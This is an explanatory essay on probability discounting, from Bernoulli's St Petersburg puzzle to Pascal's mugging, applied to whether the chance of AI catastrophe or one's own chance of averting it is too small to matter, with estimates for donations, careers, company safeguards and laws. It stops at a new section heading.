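# Ignoring unlikely catastrophes or ignoring one's own unlikely impact: two ways to discount small probabilities, applied to AI risk

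## The chance of catastrophe and the chance of changing it

Probability discounting is the view that people should treat very small probabilities as zero when they decide what to do. Most people roughly do this in daily life when they cross roads or eat in unfamiliar restaurants without weighing the slight chance that it will kill them. In the early eighteenth century, mathematicians began arguing about whether this habit is rational. The argument also matters for philanthropists and governments, because some of the causes they consider involve small probabilities and enormous stakes. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe such as human extinction, is often said to be one of them.

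Sceptics of AI safety work sometimes complain that it bets on a tiny probability. They could mean the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, or the chance that a particular donation, career or law changes whether the catastrophe happens. These can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a rule of ignoring small probabilities has very different implications depending on which of the two it covers.

A thought experiment separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of changing it. Suppose everyone knows that God will flip a fair coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger stops you in a dark alley and says he can make the coin land heads, and will do so in exchange for your wallet. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in N, where N is some absurdly large number. He reminds you that the fate of 10N people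 depends on the coin. You say that this looks a lot like a mugging. He answers that it can't be, because the outcome he is offering to prevent has a 50 per cent chance of happening.

Hardly anyone would hand over their wallet on hearing that. The chance of catastrophe is almost exactly 50 per cent whether or not you pay. Paying helps only if the coin would have landed tails and the stranger can turn it, and the chance of both is one in 2N.

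An AI catastrophe can be likely even if any one person is unlikely to avert it. A passenger on an airliner with failing engines can be fairly sure that the plane will crash and just as sure that nothing they do will prevent it. The probability of a catastrophe does set an upper limit on a person's chance of averting it. If the risk were one in a billion, that chance could be no higher than one in a billion. A higher risk raises this limit, but the person's chance of making a difference could still be anywhere from negligible to good.

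### Expected value, fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

The coin case is troubling because a respectable theory says to pay. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = Σ p(o) × v(o)

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o and v(o) is its value. A ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of £500, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £5. Standard decision theory tells a rational agent to pick the act with the highest expected value. In the alley, a one in 2N chance of rescuing 10N people comes to five people rescued from hell, in expectation, for the price of a wallet. If five is not enough, the stranger can say that there are 1,000N people and the figure becomes five hundred.

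Kosonen's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), gives two reasons to accept such a theory. First, over a long run of gambles, the average gain per gamble is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value. Second, mathematicians have proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few plausible axioms behaves as if they were maximising expected utility, which is expected value on a scale that measures how much the agent prefers each outcome. The long-run argument fails in the cases at issue here. Kosonen imagines Satan offering humanity a minuscule chance of an astronomically good future, with fifty years of torture for each failed attempt. Accepting every offer maximises expected utility but is almost certain to produce only torture.

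Philosophers call the underlying commitment fanaticism, the view that even a tiny probability of a large enough payoff is better than a certain modest good. More exactly, for any probability p above zero and any finite value u, there is some value U so large that a chance p of U, with nothing otherwise, is better than getting u for sure. In the version for losses, a tiny chance of something bad enough is worse than a certain moderate harm.

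The view is harder to reject than its name suggests. Kosonen retells a case from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas in which you have one year left to live and the devil offers to swap it for a 0.999 chance of ten happy years. You accept. He then offers 100 years at a probability of 0.999 squared, and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and reduce the probability by a tenth of a per cent. Each swap looks excellent on its own. After 50,000 of them you hold a chance of about 2 in 10²² of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you die shortly afterwards. To avoid this outcome, you must either refuse one of the swaps or deny that a chain of improvements adds up to an improvement.

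In Pascal's mugging, someone asks for a small sacrifice in return for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, which Kosonen retells, a stranger tells Pascal that he is an Operator from the Seventh Dimension and promises him a thousand quadrillion extra happy days for ten livres. If Pascal gives the story even one chance in a quadrillion, the expected gain is a thousand happy days. Some philosophers reply that Pascal's confidence in the story should fall faster than the promised reward grows. Otherwise, the mugger can always promise enough to make paying look worthwhile.

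In Bostrom's story the two probabilities are the same. Pascal can get those happy days only by paying, so the chance that he gets them if he pays is also the chance that paying makes the difference. In the coin case the outcome has a 50 per cent probability, but the chance that paying makes the difference is still tiny, and the offer still looks like a mugging. The offer is no more tempting if the coin is replaced with an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth, and the stranger claims he can deflect it by magic. This version avoids the theology, which one could otherwise blame for the reaction, since nobody has trustworthy intuitions about the end of time.

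### Bernoulli's proposal and three thresholds

Probability discounting blocks the mugging by treating any probability below a threshold, t, as zero. The probability that the mugger's story is true falls below t, so his promises add nothing to the calculation, however large he makes them.

The idea comes from a puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel, set himself. In 1713 he asked his colleague Montmort about a game in which a player throws a die until it shows a six (*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, translated by Richard Pulskamp, 2013). If the prize is one coin for a six on the first throw, two for the second, three for the third and so on, the player's expectation is six coins. If the prize instead doubles with each throw, one way of calculating the expectation, x, gives an absurd answer. The player has a one in six chance of winning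 one coin at once and a five in six chance of facing the same game with every prize doubled, which is worth 2x. So x = (1 + 10x)/6, which makes x minus a quarter of a coin, even though the player can only win. Adding up the terms one by one gives an infinite sum instead, because each further throw is 5/6 as likely as the one before and pays twice as much.

In February 1714 Bernoulli concluded that the expectation is not always the fair price, because "cases which have a very small probability must be neglected and counted for nulls". In 1728 Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, put the puzzle into its familiar form, which writers now call the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on. Every possible length of game adds half a coin to the expectation, so the total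 is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play.

Cramer argued that nobody gets more pleasure from sums beyond about 17 million coins, and capping the prize there lowers the value of the game to 13 coins. This didn't satisfy Bernoulli, who thought people refuse to pay 20 coins because they regard the loss as practically certain, whatever they feel about vast fortunes. He calculated that someone who treats chances of 1 in 32 or less as zero would value the game at two coins. But he conceded that he couldn't say where the cut-off should lie. Cramer pressed him on this, writing that a man can judge how much wealth he could enjoy but will never be able to fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

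Others named a threshold for negligible probabilities anyway. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000. His mortality tables gave this as the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day, and men of that age do not go about fearing that they will die that day (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca 2010, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*). Condorcet, a mathematician of the same century, arrived at 1 in 144,768. Kosonen reports that he took the chance that a 47-year-old man dies within 24 hours, subtracted the same chance for a 37-year-old, and reasoned that nobody worries about so small a difference. The contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton treats as negligible the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row, a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He regards the choice as partly subjective and does not claim that everyone should share his number.

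Buffon's threshold for ignoring a probability is about 200 billion times as high as Monton's. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore a one in a million chance of preventing a disaster, while Monton would give it full weight.

### Keeping the two probabilities apart

Let q be the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe if the agent does nothing. An act can help or backfire, so it has two pivotal probabilities: p+, the probability that it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and p-, the probability that it causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. The net risk reduction, d, is p+ minus p-, the amount by which the act lowers the probability of catastrophe.

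Take an invented donation to a research group, with a baseline risk of 10 per cent. The donor thinks that it has 3 chances in a million of averting the catastrophe and 1 chance in a million of causing one, perhaps because the research also helps someone build a dangerous system sooner. Four things can then happen:

| What happens | Without the donation | With the donation | Chances in a million |
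|---|---|---|---|
| The donation cannot prevent the catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 99,997 |
| The donation averts it | Catastrophe | Safe | 3 (p+) |
| The donation causes it | Safe | Catastrophe | 1 (p-) |
| The world is safe regardless | Safe | Safe | 899,999 |

The first two rows add up to q, which is 100,000 in a million, or 10 per cent. The net risk reduction d is 2 in a million, so the donation lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9998 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, this reduction saves 16,000 lives in expectation, so someone who maximises expected value may well donate. But the donation changes the outcome in only 4 cases out of a million. The 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is above all three historical thresholds, while the 3 in a million chance that the donation prevents it is above only Monton's.

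Expected value depends only on d, at least when the catastrophe is equally bad however it comes about. It can therefore hide how likely an action is to change the outcome. A reckless policy with a 5 per cent chance of averting disaster and a 5 per cent chance of causing one has a d of zero, though it is far more likely than the donation to affect whether disaster happens. Backfiring is a real possibility in AI safety, where many people in the field believe that some well-regarded projects raise the risk but disagree about which ones.

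Both pivotal probabilities compare the act with doing nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call this the outcome-comparison sense of making a difference. Direct involvement is not enough to make a difference in this sense. A researcher who fixes a fatal flaw averts nothing if a colleague would have fixed it a week later and the delay wouldn't have mattered. The comparison also requires a clear idea of what doing nothing is, and Greaves and colleagues assume there is one only for the sake of argument. For a donor, doing nothing simply means keeping the money. It is less clear what it means for the head of an AI company, since carrying on as before and stopping work could both count as doing nothing.

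### Does a high risk answer the charge?

Greaves and colleagues describe a donor, Evie, with $1,000 to give away. She can fund a global health charity that will probably do a modest amount of good, or work against human extinction, where her money has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference. A rule that ignores tiny probabilities might seem to justify choosing the health charity. In a footnote, they point out that the tiny number is "the probability that she makes a difference, not the baseline probability of extinction". Even if extinction were quite likely, her chance of preventing it could still be that small. To excuse her from funding the extinction work, the rule has to apply to the probability that she makes a difference, and they think this leads to serious problems.

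The distinction between the chance of catastrophe and the chance of changing it undermines a popular defence of AI safety. According to this defence, people who work in the field put the risk of extinction at 10, 20 or 50 per cent, not one in a sextillion; people reason about probabilities like 10 per cent every day, so working to reduce the risk is not Pascalian.

This is a fair answer to someone who thinks the danger itself is far-fetched, provided the estimates are any good. It fails for someone deciding whether to give away savings or change career, because the conclusion then requires a further premise, that if the risk is high, their own chance of averting it is high too. The coin in the alley is a counterexample to that premise. It may hold for some people, but it is much too doubtful to leave unstated.

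Defenders answer that they are usually talking about policy. For a society or the US government, the missing premise becomes that if the risk is high, society has a good chance of reducing it. Even critics of the defence tend to grant this version, with some reason, since a government can fund research on a large scale and forbid companies to build things. But the technical problem could be so hard that no feasible effort solves it in time, in which case q is high and p+ is low for the whole world as much as for Evie. Still, it is reasonable to argue to a legislature that the risk is high, even though the same argument is a poor one to give a graduate choosing a job.

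Some critics think a different probability is tiny, the chance that the future will contain septillions of people. They dispute the claim that preventing extinction is worth an astronomical amount because the future might be that large. Telling them that extinction is likely helps their case, since a higher chance of extinction makes such a future less likely.

An individual can still reject the mugging charge by arguing that p+ is not so small. One optimistic argument is that the outcome remains open, and that almost anyone likely to be weighing the question is at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. If a good idea has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through each introduction, it has a 1 in 100 million chance of reaching them. It must then change a decision, and that decision must change the outcome. Even if these last two steps greatly reduce the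 chance, it would still be vastly better than any the stranger in the alley offers, although Buffon would have ignored it too.

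## How large the two probabilities are for AI risk

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the risk of catastrophe four times since 2016. In December 2024 it asked people who had published at six leading venues how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It published the results in September 2026. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In 2023 the median answer to the same question was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

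Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. The question has no deadline and covers outcomes in which humanity survives but loses control of its future.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a narrower question. In May and June, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and 10 per cent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

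In another recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

For years, people have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at several per cent. Kosonen cites a median of 5 per cent from a survey of AI researchers published in 2018, and the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century. These figures are opinions that nobody can check against past cases. Still, anyone who roughly accepts them cannot dismiss the catastrophe as too unlikely to matter, since even 2 per cent is 200 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

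Some forecasters give much lower estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting exercise, at least one in twenty participants put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below one in a million, which both Buffon and Condorcet would have considered small enough to ignore.

### What a donation buys

Estimates of how far anyone can reduce the risk rest on much less. The one that philosophers discuss most comes from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a defence of the view that the far future matters most in many of our decisions. They observed that experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1 to 10 per cent. To be highly conservative, they assumed 0.1 per cent over the coming century. They also estimated that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1 per cent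 of this risk. So for the billion,

d = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Kosonen applies the same figures to a donor with $10,000, who supplies one part in 100,000 of the billion:

d = 0.00001 × (10,000 / 1,000,000,000) = 0.0000000001, or 1 in 10 billion.

The 0.1 per cent figure is based on surveys, and is well below what they found. The 1 per cent figure is a guess, and Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. At the time, the only major foundation focused on the problem was spending under $30 million a year on it. A billion dollars would have covered that budget for more than thirty years, so nobody had seen the effect of spending that much.

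The step from the billion to the $10,000 also assumes that every dollar has the same effect. Greaves and MacAskill made this assumption "for simplicity" in an earlier draft, quoted in the critical essay *Against longtermism*. It could be wrong in either direction. The first researchers in a new field may find the easiest and most valuable problems, in which case early money does more than average. Or a research group may need $200,000 to hire anyone, so that nineteen donations of $10,000 change nothing and the twentieth pays for a researcher. This matters little to a donor who cannot tell whether hers will be the twentieth, because a 1 in 20 chance of making twenty times the average difference has the same expected effect.

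Even at 1 in 10 billion, the chance is about 100 trillion times the one in the story of Evie. It is also larger than the estimates for other ways to protect humanity. Kosonen calculates that $10,000 would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 50 trillion if spent on pandemic prevention, and by 1 in 33,000 trillion if spent on detecting asteroids. The asteroid figure has the best evidence, because astronomers have searched almost the whole sky for objects more than ten kilometres across and have estimated how likely the remaining ones are to hit the Earth. AI safety looks millions of times better than asteroid detection, but that comparison depends on a guess about what a billion dollars would achieve.

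If we count only people alive today, the donation's 1 in 10 billion chance of saving all eight billion of them is worth 0.8 of a life in expectation. Kosonen estimates that the same $10,000 would save about 2.5 lives if spent on malaria nets. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper gives a similar example, spending $1 billion on a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, which might seem fanatical because the money could help many people almost for certain.

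If the baseline risk is higher, the same spending lowers the chance of catastrophe by more, provided that $1 billion still removes 1 per cent of the risk. With a risk of 10 per cent, $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 and $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 100 million. But if researchers have raised their risk estimates because the problem now looks harder, $1 billion probably removes a smaller share of the risk than it once would have.

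Some years ago, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours made a more optimistic estimate for funders, that an extra $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1 per cent. This effect of the money is also a guess. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a forum post that uses the estimate, notes that it could mean 1 per cent of the risk or one percentage point. The post favours the first reading, and assumes thirty years of spending and a total risk of 10 per cent. On those assumptions, $3 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000, and a donor's $10,000 lowers it by about 1 in 300 million. If 80,000 Hours meant a percentage point, both reductions are ten times as large.

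### What a career buys

People who debate AI safety online often say that one person's career lowers the risk by about 50 in a million. This number comes from a simple model. It supposes that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number would be 100,000, and that a workforce of the ideal size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. Each new person adds less than the one before, along a logarithmic curve. With n people in the field, the total reduction is

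R(n) = 20% × ln(n) / ln(100,000).

Going from 350 people to 351 raises R by about 0.005 percentage points, or 50 in a million.

The workforce of 350 is the only input that anyone could count. The 20 points, the 100,000 people and the shape of the curve are guesses. With n = 350, the formula gives just over 10 percentage points, so the model assumes that the existing workforce has already lowered the probability of catastrophe by that much. Anyone who doubts this has reason to expect less from the next recruit too. Each recruit's effect also shrinks as the field grows. In the model, when 3,500 people are already at work, one more lowers the risk by only 5 in a million.

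A second version drops the curve and assumes that growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, with each new person contributing equally. That gives about 10 in a million per person. A third version assumes that the people already in the field together lower the risk by 10 points, and that the most productive tenth of them do 90 per cent of the good. The average contribution is then 286 in a million, but the median researcher contributes only 31. Even someone who outperforms 90 per cent of the field contributes 269 in a million, which is below the average because a few people at the very top raise it so much. A student with no idea how good she will be might reasonably use the average, but most people who have worked in the field for ten years should not.

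All three versions probably overstate a typical applicant's impact. If she takes a job that another capable person would have filled, she adds only the difference between her work and theirs. Most research papers also have little influence.

Even if the model's figure of 50 in a million were fifty times too high, a career spent reducing AI risk would still be an excellent choice for someone who maximises expected value. It would lower the risk by one in a million, which saves 8,000 of the people now alive, in expectation. The best global health charities need roughly $5,000 to save a life, so a donor would have to give them $40 million to do as much good.

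### Companies and governments

A company that builds advanced AI has more direct control, since it can prevent catastrophes that its own systems would otherwise cause. Its chance of averting one with a new safeguard is roughly

p+ = q × s × e × (1 − r),

where s is the share of the risk that comes from its own systems, e is the chance that the safeguard works, and r is the chance that another company then causes a catastrophe anyway. Take some invented numbers: a 10 per cent risk, a fifth of it from this company, a safeguard with a 1 in 10 chance of working, and even odds that a competitor brings about the catastrophe regardless. The company's chance of averting catastrophe is then 1 in 1,000. A survey can inform the first of these numbers, and the other three require judgement.

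Much depends on r, which depends on the kind of catastrophe. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study that put the AI Impacts question to AI models, also asked them for the most likely cause. The options included accidents at organisations with a weak safety culture, and races in which competition compels companies to release unsafe systems. A careful company can prevent its own accidents, but if it holds back in a race, it may only let someone else take the lead.

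People inside the companies disagree about how much one of them can do alone. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, cites Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as thinking that the companies exaggerate how far the danger is purely a coordination problem and that they could simply stop on their own. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. This is a claim about his own p+, but he does not give a number for it.

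The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the risk by 2100 at 10 per cent if AI progresses rapidly and 2 per cent if it progresses slowly. As a rough estimate, a government that could slow AI progress from the rapid scenario to the slow one might therefore lower the risk by up to 8 percentage points. If a proposed law had a 1 in 100 chance of causing that slowdown, passing it would lower the risk by up to 8 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,250.

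The experts' forecasts are on record, but the 1 in 100 is made up, and the calculation assumes that speed itself causes the extra deaths. The panel's written explanations partly support that assumption, because optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But a world where technical limits slow progress may be safer than one where a law does. One country's law may also do little to slow progress in other countries.

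An individual who campaigns for such a law has a much smaller chance of making the difference than the legislature that passes it. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. If a restriction is coming anyway, a campaigner may only make it happen sooner.

### When safety work raises the risk

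Safety work can backfire by drawing attention to AI. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, another forum post, quotes a speaker who repeats the claim that warnings about AI helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up AI progress overall. The speaker does not vouch for the claim but complains that effective altruists, many of whom work to reduce AI risk, have paid it little attention.

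Safeguards can also backfire if they work only for a while. If they prevent a system's small failures, people may keep making it more powerful, and it will do more damage when it finally fails. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise this worry in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* It is serious if failure is inevitable, but much weaker if early safeguards give researchers time to learn how to prevent the large failure too.

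An estimate of p+ needs an estimate of p- beside it, but the published figures rarely include one. The 1 in 10 billion for a donation and the 50 in a million for a career are both figures for d, which is p+ minus p-. A career with a d of 50 in a million could have a p+ of 50 in a million and no chance of doing harm, or a p+ of 150 in a million and a p- of 100 in a million. The chance of averting a catastrophe exceeds Buffon's threshold of 100 in a million only in the second case.

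The smaller the expected benefit of a donation, the smaller the risk of harm needed to cancel it. If a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe, an overlooked 1 in 5 billion chance of causing one makes it worse than not donating. Nobody can estimate either probability that finely. A donor can still have reason to think her donation is more likely to help than to harm, for instance because the research she funds makes AI systems easier to control without making them more capable. Without such a reason, she does not know whether d is positive.

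### The estimates beside the thresholds

The table sets these estimates beside the three historical thresholds. It assumes that p- is zero, so that p+ and d are the same.

| What happens | Probability | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (about 1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for asteroid detection averts extinction | 1 in 33,000 trillion | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
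| $10,000 for pandemic prevention averts extinction | 1 in 50 trillion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| $10,000 for AI safety averts catastrophe, cautious estimate | 1 in 10 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| The same, from the 80,000 Hours estimate | 1 in 300 million | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| One more researcher does, in a field of 3,500 | 1 in 200,000 | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
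| One more researcher does, equal contributions | 1 in 100,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| $1 billion for AI safety does, cautious estimate | 1 in 100,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| The median existing researcher does | 1 in 32,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| One more researcher does, in a field of 350 | 1 in 20,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| The average existing researcher does | 1 in 3,500 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
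| A law to slow AI does (partly invented) | 1 in 1,250 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A company's safeguard does (invented) | 1 in 1,000 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| $3 billion does, from the 80,000 Hours estimate | 1 in 1,000 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 1 in 50 to 1 in 10 | Counts | Counts | Counts |

Under Monton's threshold, nobody in the table could ignore AI safety on the grounds that their chance of making a difference is too small. Even the cautious figure for a $10,000 donation is about 200,000 times his threshold. Under Buffon's, the donor and most researchers would ignore their chance of making a difference, and a philanthropist with a billion dollars might too. Under Condorcet's, the answer for a new researcher can depend on whether the field has 350 people or 3,500. A billion dollars from one philanthropist passes his threshold, but the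 same amount from 100,000 people giving $10,000 each does not, unless their chances are counted collectively.

### Acting on one-in-a-million risks

Another way to find a threshold is to look at the risks people already take precautions against. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flying hours, and fewer than one flight in a million has an engine failure that leads to a fatal crash. Airlines still prepare elaborately for engine failures. They fly aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, and their pilots rehearse failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. A pilot who skipped a rehearsal would almost certainly never crash as a result, so each precaution averts only a fraction of an already tiny risk. Passengers nevertheless consider a pilot who prepares conscientious, and would be alarmed if he dismissed the rehearsal as a Pascal's mugging.

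Similarly, the chance that one vote decides an election is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. In a close election with more than ten million voters, it can be below one in a million. Someone who votes because the better party would improve millions of lives is not obviously making a mistake.

On this argument, a chance of one in a million or more should not count as Pascalian. That threshold is deliberately conservative, and the argument does not settle how to treat much smaller chances. Every career estimate in the table meets the threshold, as does the cautious estimate for $1 billion. The $10,000 donation does not meet it, so it would need some further defence.

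Critics reply that these precautions take little time, a few hours for a rehearsal and less for a vote, whereas a career takes most of a working life. One critic accepts the figure of 50 in a million for AI safety, but he would not devote his life to a religion if that were the chance that it was both true and his efforts would make the difference, even for infinite bliss. For the same reason, he considers it Pascalian to devote a career to nuclear policy, but not to work on it among many other things.

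The critics are right that the comparison with aviation is uneven, because it compares a single flight with a researcher's whole career. If careful preparation averts a crash on one flight in ten million, a pilot who makes 15,000 flights has about a 1 in 670 chance of averting a crash during his career. That is 30 times an AI safety researcher's chance under the logarithmic model. The pilot also gets people to their destinations every day, even if he never averts a crash. But averting a crash would save a few hundred passengers, while the researcher might save everyone. Her sacrifice may also be smaller than it sounds, since she earns a salary and gives up only the difference between this career and her next best one.

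It is less clear that a rule about small probabilities should take the size of the sacrifice into account. Expected value calculations already weigh the sacrifice against the benefits, and a career that saves 8,000 lives in expectation easily justifies the sacrifice it requires. Probability discounting depends only on whether a probability is above the threshold t. The threshold would have to rise with the sacrifice to let people ignore a chance of 50 in a million when they choose a career but not when they fasten a seat belt, and defenders of such a threshold would need to explain why it should rise.

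A better objection to the analogy is that airlines have records of engine failures and political scientists have data on close elections, while the career figure comes from multiplying a few guesses and could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Some people therefore reserve the word "Pascalian" for probabilities without solid evidence. On their view, a one in a trillion chance of stopping an asteroid deserves full weight if good astronomical data support it. Others would reduce a doubtful estimate until they believed it and then treat it like any other probability. This approach keeps ordinary expected value reasoning but offers little guidance on how far to reduce the estimate.

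A person who is unsure how much probability she may ignore over a lifetime could also compromise by giving part of her money or time to long shots and the rest to things that will probably work. She could then donate $10,000 to AI safety and turn down a career in it, even though, on the estimates above, the career is 500,000 times as likely to avert a catastrophe.

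## How rules that ignore unlikely outcomes work

Bernoulli proposed that cases with a very small probability should count for nothing. Anyone who follows this proposal must decide what counts as one case and what to do with the probability of the ignored cases. The simplest answers lead to absurd choices. Philosophers have since found a version that avoids these absurdities, but it has serious problems of its own. All of these rules are forms of outcome-based discounting, because they ignore unlikely ways the world could turn out, whether or not the agent has much chance of changing them.

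### Deleting the unlikely outcomes

Naive discounting works in three steps. List the possible outcomes of an option, delete every outcome whose probability is below t, and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one again. The option's score is then

score = Σ p(o) × v(o) / Σ p(o),

where both sums run over the outcomes that remain. Bernoulli skipped the scaling. When he ignored chances of 1 in 32 or less in the St Petersburg game, he kept four outcomes worth half a coin each, which made two coins. Those outcomes have a total probability of only 15/16, so his sum treats the missing 1/16 as a chance of winning nothing. With the scaling, the game is worth about 2.13 coins.

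Naive discounting blocks Pascal's mugging, but it also removes outcomes that nobody would want to ignore. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that picks a random whole number between −1 and some large number N, and pays the player that many dollars. If N is a million, the average prize is about half a million dollars and the most the player can lose is one dollar, so the game is clearly worth playing. But each number has only about a one in a million chance of being picked. Someone who ignores chances below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 must therefore ignore every outcome, which leaves nothing to average.

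A rule can ignore a likely outcome in the same way if we divide that outcome finely enough. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, spread evenly over the century's 877,000 or so hours. Treated as a single outcome, the catastrophe has a probability a thousand times Buffon's threshold. But the chance that it begins in any particular hour is about 1 in 9 million. If we list a catastrophe beginning in each hour as a separate outcome, each one falls below the threshold, so the rule ignores the whole 10 per cent and the scaling makes a safe century certain. The same happens with Monton's much lower threshold if we divide the century into microseconds.

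Kosonen calls this the outcome individuation problem. The natural solution is to treat two outcomes as one unless the agent prefers one to the other. A catastrophe on a rainy day then counts as the same outcome as an equally bad one on a dry day. But catastrophes at different hours still count as different outcomes, because most of us would prefer a catastrophe at four o'clock, which gives eight billion people an extra hour of life, to one at three.

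Another solution is to lower the threshold whenever it would exclude every outcome. This works for Pruss's game but not for the catastrophe, where the safe century is a single outcome with a probability of 90 per cent, so the threshold stays where it is. The solution also fails when every outcome has a probability of exactly zero. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give the example of a prize of x years of happy life, where x could be any number between 0 and 1. The chance of any exact length is zero, so any threshold above zero excludes every length.

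*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay that defends discounting, proposes merging neighbouring outcomes until each group is likely enough to count. This would handle both Pruss's game and the hourly catastrophes correctly, but it can also count unlikely prizes that discounting is meant to exclude. Suppose t is one in a million and an option offers a 1 in 1.5 million chance of ten million units of value, plus an equal chance of a single unit. Each prize alone is too unlikely to count. Merged, they become a 1.33 in a million chance of about five million units, which is worth almost seven units. The essay therefore merges only prizes of similar size, say within a factor of ten. It notes that this fails for an option with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times as large as the last, but suggests that probably no theory can value such an option sensibly.

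### Tiebreakers

Naive discounting has another fault, even when everyone agrees on what the outcomes are. Suppose someone offers you a free ticket that pays $1,000,000 with a probability below t and otherwise pays nothing. Naive discounting ignores the possible payout, so it values the ticket at zero, the same as having no ticket. But the ticket cannot leave you worse off and might make you rich. Treating the two options as equal violates statewise dominance, the principle that one act is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state.

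Lexical discounting is meant to fix this with a tiebreaker. It ranks options by their naive scores first, then ranks any that tie by ordinary expected value, including the small probabilities. The free ticket then correctly comes out ahead of no ticket.

The repair works only for exact ties. Kosonen shows this with two options, A and B, whose prizes depend on which of four states obtains:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
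|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| A pays | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B pays | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B pays $90 more than A in state 2 and the same everywhere else, so B is plainly better. Set the threshold at 0.03, which is far too high for real use but keeps the arithmetic simple. A has a 0.50 chance of $10 and a 0.01 chance of $100. B has a 0.49 chance of $10 and a 0.02 chance of $100. Both rules delete the $100 prize from each option, which leaves

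A: 0.50 × $10 / 0.99 = $5.05

B: 0.49 × $10 / 0.98 = $5.00.

The rule ranks the worse option above B, and the tiebreaker does not apply because the scores are not tied. B scores lower because raising the prize in state 2 from $10 to $100 moves that 1 per cent chance from an outcome the rule counts to one it ignores.

One could first rule out any option that another dominates, then apply the rule to the rest. Kosonen finds this ad hoc, and Beckstead and Thomas point out that it doesn't help when one option nearly dominates another. If B paid $9.99 in state 1, a cent less than A, neither option would dominate the other. B would score just under $5, so the rule would still favour A, giving up an extra $90 in state 2 to gain a cent in state 1.

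### Trimming both ends

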